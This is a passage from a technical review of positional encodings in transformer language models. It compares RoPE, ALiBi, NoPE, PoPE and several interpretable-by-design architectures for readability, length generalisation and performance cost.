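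Urrutia and colleagues found a similar difference in GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on versions of the tasks with one jump and no written reasoning. With 100 tokens, all three scored below 10 per cent on the number task and above 65 per cent on the letter task. These results can't be attributed to RoPE, because the developers have not disclosed the models' encodings and language models may be bad at counting for other reasons.

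### Do mechanisms that generalise have simpler descriptions?

The best argument that length generalisation goes with interpretability is that a rule stated in offsets is short and applies at any length. For a slash head with 32 rotation planes, 64 numbers give the positional kernel at every distance. A table with a separate score for every allowed pair of 1,024 positions would have about 525,000 entries and none for position 1,025. Han's calculation also supports the link, because a description of the encoding, the fitted kernel and the task was enough to predict which single-head models would generalise.

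Theoretical work also supports the idea that simple rules generalise more readily. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) study NoPE transformers that compute with a fixed number of digits. They prove that if two such models give the same outputs on all inputs up to a certain length, they also agree on all longer inputs. That length can be enormous, but its proven upper bound is lower for smaller models.

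They also consider an idealised learner that picks at random from the models that fit its training data. This learner needs fewer examples when a small transformer can compute the target. However, a person may not be able to understand a small transformer, and real training does not pick models at random.

The same work shows why training length matters. Two rules can agree on every short input and differ on longer ones, so no number of short examples can tell them apart. Just above the length needed to tell the rules apart, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with that length, and a few longer examples may help more than many short ones. An analyst has a similar problem, because a simple description that fits a head on every short text may be one of several that fit equally well.

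A mechanism that is simple to describe may not generalise. Singh's head with learned vectors, for example, tended to settle near position 14 when training penalised large weights and the target was one place back. Attending to position 14 is a simple rule, but it fails on longer inputs. The rule "look back 20 tokens" is just as simple, but it copies lists of only one length. Whether a rule generalises depends on whether it refers to something that stays the same as the input grows, such as a fixed offset, the first token or a matching symbol.

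With ALiBi, steady perplexity can also come from a simple rule that makes little use of the extra text. In a long text, the share of a head's kernel that lies beyond a distance $D$ is $e^{-m_h D}$, where $m_h$ is the head's slope. For the shallowest standard slope, 1/256, only 1.8 per cent of the kernel lies beyond 1,024 tokens. For the next shallowest slope in a model with eight heads, the share is 0.03 per cent. Unless strong content matches outweigh the penalty, a model trained on 1,024 tokens will attend over nearly the same distances in a text of any length. Its perplexity can stay steady, and an analyst can easily see why, but the model may still fail to find a distant fact, as ordinary ALiBi models usually did in Schröder and colleagues' tests on real documents.

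Models can also generalise well without an obvious positional rule. NoPE models did best in two of the comparisons above, but they compute position from the causal mask, so analysts have to find that signal with probes and interventions. DroPE removes the fixed rotation planes that make a RoPE head easier to inspect. In both cases, the change that helps with longer inputs also removes an explicit signal that an analyst could have read.

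With random numbering, the gap between neighbouring tokens varies during training, so a RoPE head can't learn one fixed rotation that always selects the previous token. At test time the gaps are even, but their size depends on the length of the input. Any previous-token head in a model trained this way must also use some other signal, such as one derived from the causal mask. The model may handle longer inputs better but use a more complicated rule to find the previous token.

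Symbolic heads are the best case for a link between length generalisation and interpretability, since they generalise furthest in length in Urrutia's experiments and can be described briefly as attending to the token that matches. But that description doesn't involve position, and the encoding helps mainly by not disturbing the match, as with NoPE and very slow rotations. The claim that mechanisms which generalise are easier to describe is therefore more plausible for individual heads than for encodings.

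### Where the two rankings part

Encodings can be ranked by how much of a head's positional kernel an analyst can know without running the model. The table compares this ranking with Kazemnejad's, which is based on longer tasks.

| Encoding | What an analyst can read directly | Order by readability | Order on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi | The whole kernel, before training | 1 | 3 |
| T5's learned biases | The whole kernel, after training | 2 | 2 |
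| RoPE | The planes and their speeds, but each key has its own kernel | 3 | 4 |
| Sinusoidal vectors | The position directions, which mix with content after the input | 4 | 5 |
| NoPE | No separate position signal | 5 | 1 |

The readability column is a judgement based mainly on the formulas, and an analyst who cared most about precise edits might rank RoPE first. The two rankings match fairly well for the four explicit encodings, with a rank correlation of 0.8. Adding NoPE lowers the correlation to −0.1, because it is the hardest to read but did best on longer tasks. Five encodings are too few for these figures to do more than summarise the table.

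The disagreement also depends on which ability is measured. NoPE did well on longer tasks and new distances, but Dong's NoPE model lost its ability to predict text at twice its training length. ALiBi, the easiest encoding to read, was designed to keep perplexity steady and does so. On perplexity, the available results therefore rank ALiBi above NoPE, which matches their order on readability.

A change to an encoding can also improve retrieval without making the kernel harder to read, as Schröder and colleagues' logarithmic version of ALiBi did.

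## Choosing an encoding for the sake of interpretability

Developers of large models have mostly chosen encodings for accuracy and for performance on long inputs. A few research groups have chosen how their models handle position partly to make the models easier to analyse. These models are small but give some idea of how much such a choice can help and what its drawbacks are.

### Position vectors for queries and keys only

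Elhage and colleagues made such a choice in 2021 for their one- and two-layer models. They used ordinary sinusoidal vectors, but added them to a token's vector immediately before multiplying by the query and key weights. The attention score is then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i + p_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j + p_j)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

and neither the values nor the residual stream receive a position vector. This rules out pointer arithmetic, in which heads copy position vectors between tokens and calculate with them. RoPE would also have ruled it out, but with what they call "distorted QK matrices", since a rotary head has a different effective matrix for every offset. Here each head has one matrix for all offsets.

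The formula has the same four terms as an ordinary first-layer score with added position vectors, but it holds in every layer with the same $p_i$. If two tokens have fixed residual-stream vectors, the difference between their scores at position $j$ doesn't depend on $j$, because $p_j$ cancels. LayerNorm doesn't interfere with this, since the model adds the position vectors after it. The position-position term is less compact than an ALiBi slope. With the 2,048-token context of these models, it can take a different value for each of about 2.1 million pairs of positions, unless the head has learned a regular rule such as "one token back".

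The restriction simplified the search for induction heads but didn't prevent mistakes. The researchers first reported that the induction heads in their two-layer model drew on a single first-layer head. After correcting a bug in their software, they found that two of the induction heads also drew on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

Elhage and colleagues considered a similar change for LayerNorm, which complicates many of their equations. Batch normalisation uses a fixed scale after training, so an analyst can fold it into the neighbouring weights. They suggested that training future models with batch normalisation might be worthwhile, despite the problems it causes in transformers.

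TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, offers a version of the same encoding with learned vectors. The encoding was originally designed for efficiency, since it lets a model reuse stored vectors as its window slides along a text, which is difficult when they contain absolute positions. The library's author included it mostly because induction heads form more easily with it. The author isn't sure why, but guesses that it is because the model has only one way to build an induction head instead of two. That could be right if two half-formed circuits compete during training, but testing it would require tracking both as they develop.

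### Position in weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed much more than the encoding. They trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This left each neuron with fewer connections for an analyst to trace.

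For each of 20 simple coding tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else in the model frozen at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

Most of these models have no positional encoding. Gao and colleagues found that omitting it had little effect on the loss, but most of their experiments used texts of only 256 tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence about long texts, where the position signal from the causal mask is weaker.

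Some of their earlier models used learned absolute vectors in an unusual way. Instead of adding the position vector to the token's embedding, the model attached it as extra channels that every layer could read but none could change. If $x$ is the rest of the residual stream and $p$ the attached vector, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left(x_i^\top A\,x_j + x_i^\top B\,p_j + p_i^\top C\,x_j + p_i^\top D\,p_j\right),$$

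where $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are separate blocks of the head's QK matrix. An analyst could subtract the last term in any layer to remove a head's pure preference for certain positions. GPT-2 small comes close to this arrangement without any help, since it keeps position in directions that token embeddings hardly use, but its later layers can write over those directions. Gao and colleagues report that the read-only channels made their models more interpretable, with sparser activations inside the attention heads.

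One of their circuits shows the practical value of a mechanism that people can follow. To close a Python list with one bracket or two, the model must determine whether the list is nested. One head attends evenly to the whole text and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. With $k$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens, the average is proportional to

$$\frac{k}{n}.$$

A later head compares this average with a threshold. Two brackets in 20 tokens give the same average as one bracket in ten, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that lengthening a nested list made the model close it incorrectly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. A NoPE model can compute position from the same averaging operation, which weakens with length for the same reason.

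### Separate streams for tokens and context

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, divided the residual stream into two parts. One holds the original token embeddings and stays frozen. Attention and MLPs can read from it but write only to the other part. Attention always takes its values from the frozen part, so an analyst knows that a head moves information from the original embeddings, not from a mixture that earlier layers computed.

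Their main design, the Late Fusion Architecture, also keeps the channels of different attention heads separate. They compared it with a standard transformer and two variants, all with six layers and trained on simple children's stories.

| Design | Parameters | Validation loss | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 22.2 million | 1.811 | – |
| Frozen token stream only | 21.2 million | 1.840 | 1.6% |
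| Late Fusion: separate channels in attention too | 18.5 million | 1.906 | 5.2% |
| Separate channels in attention and MLPs | 13.4 million | 2.102 | 16.0% |

The more constrained models are also smaller, which probably explains part of the increase.

Kerce and Fox used sentences such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", with the nouns in either order, to measure how position affects a head. A head's score is the difference between its average attention to the correct noun when that noun comes last and when it comes first. In the last two layers, the highest score was 0.276 in their Late Fusion model and 0.058 in the standard one. Kerce and Fox conclude that position stays visible in the deep layers of their model but not in those of the standard one. However, a high score shows only that a head's attention depends on the order of the nouns, not that the model stores position separately.

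They then turned down the outputs of the most position-dependent heads and measured how much this weakened the attention's preference for the correct noun. The preference fell by 0.16 standard deviations in the Late Fusion model and by 0.67 in the standard one. This comparison is flawed because the Late Fusion model's position-dependent heads are mostly in the last two layers, while the standard model's are in the first two. Changing the output of an early head can affect attention in every later layer, but changing the output of a head in the last layer can't affect attention at all. The difference in depth could therefore account for much of the result.

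The new design also did better on a simpler measure. On average, 42 per cent of its heads attended more to the same noun in both orders, compared with 19 per cent in the standard model, but this result came from only three pairs of sentences.

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) describes a related design in which attention writes to one stream and MLPs write to the other. The design also restricts how information passes between heads. The strictest version keeps each head's channels separate in both attention and MLPs. The version Kerce and Fox recommend lets heads exchange information in attention, with one number for each pair of heads. A layer with six heads has a table of 36 such numbers for its values and another for its outputs, and an analyst can read both tables directly.

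The strictest version raised the loss by 8 per cent compared with unrestricted mixing, and the recommended version raised it by 2.5 per cent. But the model with unrestricted mixing already had two streams, and a separate test found that dividing the stream raised the loss by about 3 per cent. The recommended version's total increase in loss over a model with an undivided stream is therefore probably closer to 6 per cent. Kerce and Fox also warn that the increase may be greater in larger models trained on more varied text, since their models had at most 29 million parameters and were trained on school materials.

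These designs are better evidence about the trade-offs of interpretable architectures than about positional encoding. Kerce and Fox say explicitly that the Dual-Stream model's separation is between token information and context, not between content and position.

### The disentangled transformer

The disentangled transformer, which Friedman and colleagues introduced in 2023, does keep position separate. It has no MLPs, and each layer attaches its output to the token's vector instead of adding it, so earlier information stays intact in its own dimensions. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, give its attention score as

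$$s_{ij} = h_i^\top W_A\,h_j + h_i^\top r_{i-j},$$

where $h_i$ is the token's full vector, $W_A$ is a single matrix that replaces the query and key weights, and $r_{i-j}$ is a learned vector for each distance. The position term can depend on the current token but not on the earlier one. A head's preference between two earlier tokens with fixed vectors is therefore the same at every distance, in any layer.

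The model also tags each vector that a head moves with a learned label for the distance. The label has its own dimensions, so an analyst can read the positional information there without first finding it with PCA or a probe.

D'Angelo and Flammarion used this design to study a task in which each symbol depends on one of the last few symbols. How often each distance matters varies from sequence to sequence, and the model has to work this out as it reads. They constructed a three-layer solution by hand:

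1. The first layer attends to the last few symbols and records how well each distance explains the current one.
2. The second layer averages these records over the sequence.
3. The third layer uses the averages to decide how much attention to give each distance when predicting the next symbol.

In one case, researchers wrote out a positional algorithm in full and could then recognise it in transformers they trained from scratch, because the attention patterns the transformers learned closely matched it.

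The design can't scale up in this form, because attaching outputs makes the vectors longer in every layer. With $H$ heads and labels of length $d_R$, the length after layer $\ell$ is

$$d_\ell = (1+H)\,d_{\ell-1} + H\,d_R.$$

Each layer slightly more than doubles the length of the vectors if it has one head, and multiplies it by more than 13 if it has 12. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, would need vectors more than 20 trillion times as long as the ones it started with.

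### Polar encoding

PoPE, the polar encoding that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proposed, can be used at a more practical scale. They designed it to separate "what" from "where" because they thought that mixing the two was limiting RoPE's performance, not to make models easier to interpret. Each number in a query or key becomes the size of one rotating component, after a function called softplus makes it positive. The score is

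$$s_{ij} = \sum_{r=1}^{d} \mu_{q,r}\,\mu_{k,r}\cos\big((j-i)\theta_r + \delta_r\big),$$

where the sizes $\mu$ come from content and the constants $\delta_r$ are the same for all tokens.

An analyst can therefore calculate from the constants where each component peaks. Since $\delta_r$ lies between $-2\pi$ and 0, the nearest peak is at a distance of

$$\frac{2\pi + \delta_r}{\theta_r}.$$

With $\theta_r = 0.1$ and $\delta_r = -6$, that is about 2.8 tokens back, whatever the tokens are. But PoPE has twice as many frequencies per head as RoPE, and trained PoPE models spread their activity over more of them, so an analyst has more components to examine.

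To test the separation, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained models to find a letter in a string and name the letter a given number of places away. For the string QHKFSR, the letter S and a shift of −3, the answer is H. The PoPE models averaged 95 per cent accuracy and the RoPE models 11 per cent. PoPE's advantage on ordinary web text was small but consistent.

| Parameters | RoPE perplexity | PoPE perplexity |
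|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 21.55 | 21.33 |
| 253 million | 18.88 | 18.55 |
| 774 million | 15.85 | 15.45 |

PoPE models trained on 1,024-token texts also kept their perplexity fairly stable up to 10,240 tokens, while the RoPE models deteriorated. The test implementation needed twice the memory for queries and keys, although Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe a way to avoid this. These results show that separating content from position more cleanly need not reduce performance. The experiments did not measure how well researchers could explain the models, so it is still unclear whether PoPE's heads are easier to understand in practice.

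### The argument for an interpretable encoding

A developer who chooses an encoding to make a model easier to understand has to accept four claims:

1. The encoding affects how well analysts can find and edit mechanisms that use position.
2. The benefit survives in deep, large models.
3. The cost in performance is acceptable.
4. The benefit is large enough to influence developers' choices.

Each claim is plausible for at least one encoding, but the argument holds only if all four are true of the same encoding. ALiBi, for example, fits the first claim well but performs less well when models have to retrieve distant information.

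### Does the encoding make enough difference?

The formulas give good reason to think the encoding matters, because a head's preference between two fixed vectors can reverse as distance changes under RoPE but not under ALiBi.

One objection is that better tools could make up for this. Researchers can already describe a slash head in a RoPE model with roughly one curve for all tokens, and they can stop individual rotations without changing anything else. Urrutia and colleagues used their measure of positional and symbolic behaviour to follow the heads of a RoPE model throughout training. Because most open models use RoPE, a tool built for it is useful for many models, while a rarer encoding would need its own tools.

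These tools work best on heads that are almost purely positional or purely symbolic. Heads that combine varied content with fast rotation still need a separate curve for each key, however good the software. If such heads are rare in large models, better tools could remove most of RoPE's disadvantage.

Another objection is that a clear description may be wrong. Interventions on GPT-2 small showed that its previous-token heads do not rotate the input vectors by one step, although the helix in the model suggests that they do. A clean encoding could make such mistakes more likely if analysts accept a neat explanation without testing it.

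Gao and colleagues found that their circuits could still do their tasks when they froze the rest of the model at its average values, and that the model did badly when they removed only the circuit. They still call this an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful to what the model does.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) checked whether people could understand single weights in sparse models. They removed one MLP weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered. They then tested each rule on text that the language model hadn't seen.

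| Model | Weights explained on the original text | Weights reliably explained on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models provide the best comparison because they have the same architecture. Comparing them suggests that sparse weights really are easier to explain. The table also supports the objection, since nearly all the apparent explanations for Pythia failed the stricter test. But the study varied sparsity and examined MLP weights, so it can't show whether a cleaner positional encoding leads to more faithful explanations of attention.

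### Does the benefit survive in large models?

The claim that choosing a particular encoding makes a model easier to interpret has the least support. One reason to doubt it is that models compute position themselves, as GPT-2 small does even though it is given learned position vectors. Elhage's design keeps the supplied position vectors out of the residual stream, but the causal mask can still create a position signal there, which attention heads could then copy.

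A signal that the model computes can also be easy to understand. The bracket circuit computes an average through a single value channel, and the researchers understood the circuit well enough to predict its mistakes. But they found it in a model with very sparse weights, and the same operation could be much harder to trace in a dense model.

The models' small size is another problem. Elhage's models had at most two layers, Kerce and Fox's had at most 29 million parameters, and D'Angelo and Flammarion's construction has three layers. Gao and colleagues found that wider sparse models offered a better balance between ability and interpretability, but they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also warn that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

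They suggest that small interpretable models could still help if small and large transformers learn similar circuits. Researchers could study a circuit in a sparse model and then look for it in a dense one. The bracket error appeared in both kinds of model, which is encouraging. To study position this way, though, researchers would probably need two models with the same encoding. Retrieval relies on different mechanisms in RoPE models and hybrids, so a small model without a positional encoding could be a poor guide to the positional heads of a large RoPE model.

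Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with "bridges" that translate between their internal vectors and those of an ordinary dense model. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of whether a string began with a single or double quotation mark. When they translated this change into the dense model, that model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. Making a similar change to a positional signal, such as the distance to the previous bracket, would directly test whether an interpretable model can explain how an ordinary one handles position.

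### Is the cost acceptable?

How much performance suffers depends on how much of the model has to change. To make the designs easier to compare, the table shows the reported losses converted to perplexity, assuming the losses use natural logarithms, as is standard.

| Change | Largest model tested | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PoPE instead of RoPE | 774 million parameters | 1 to 2.5% lower |
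| NoPE instead of learned vectors | 1.3 billion | 0.4% higher |
| Dual-Stream: one number per pair of heads instead of free mixing | 29 million | about 6% higher |
| Late Fusion instead of a standard transformer | 18.5 million | about 10% higher |
| Dual-Stream: fully separate heads instead of free mixing | 29 million | about 22% higher |

Changing the encoding alone raises perplexity slightly, much less than restricting the whole architecture does. Doubling the parameters of Gopalakrishnan's smallest RoPE model lowered its perplexity by about 12 per cent, so a 6 per cent increase would cancel roughly half of that improvement. This comparison is only approximate because the models and training texts differ.

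Weight sparsity requires far more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. That may be acceptable for a small research model, but they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

Perplexity also doesn't reflect some important drawbacks. For a model meant to read long documents, ALiBi's poor retrieval of distant facts would matter more than a difference of a few per cent in perplexity.

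### Would developers choose it?

The main objection is that developers choose encodings for long-context performance, and recent hybrids are consistent with this. Enouen and Galhotra tested 665-million-parameter models on RULER, a set of 13 long-context tasks. At a length of 16,000 tokens, a model with RoPE and full attention in every layer scored 47.1, while a hybrid with RoPE in its local layers and NoPE in its global ones scored 58.3. Few developers would give up that improvement for an encoding that is easier to interpret.

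Even researchers whose main goal is interpretability may not choose the encoding that makes models easiest to interpret. Gao and colleagues found that read-only position channels made their models easier to interpret, but used no positional encoding in most of their experiments.

Performance and interpretability don't always conflict, however. Gemma 4's developers chose p-RoPE for practical reasons, and it also makes the heads easier to analyse. Limiting RoPE to local layers, as some hybrids do, makes the rotary heads easier to describe because, as Enouen and Galhotra point out, the range of distances RoPE has to encode then stays the same however long the text is. With a window of 128 tokens, an analyst has only 128 offsets to consider. In a 64-dimensional head with the original base, the slowest 11 of the 32 planes turn by less than a twentieth of a circle across the whole window, so their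 contribution to a token's attention score hardly changes with its distance.

The global layers of such a hybrid are harder to analyse in one respect, because they have no explicit position signal. An analyst has to work out how the model computes any order information these layers use.

Enouen and Galhotra make a different case for using interpretability in design. They argue that developers should study how an architecture changes a model's mechanisms and use what they learn to get the behaviour they want. For example, they predicted that the hybrid would have trouble with similar keys because it relies more on content, a weakness that its overall RULER score had hidden. A developer building a system to search thousands of nearly identical product codes might therefore prefer RoPE in every layer, despite its lower average score.

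This argument requires researchers to understand the alternative encodings well enough to predict where each will fail, but the chosen encoding need not be easy to interpret. Developers who care only about performance therefore have a reason to support the work.

Interpretability is most likely to determine the choice when two encodings perform about equally well, as ordinary RoPE and the 75 per cent version of p-RoPE did in Barbero and colleagues' tests.
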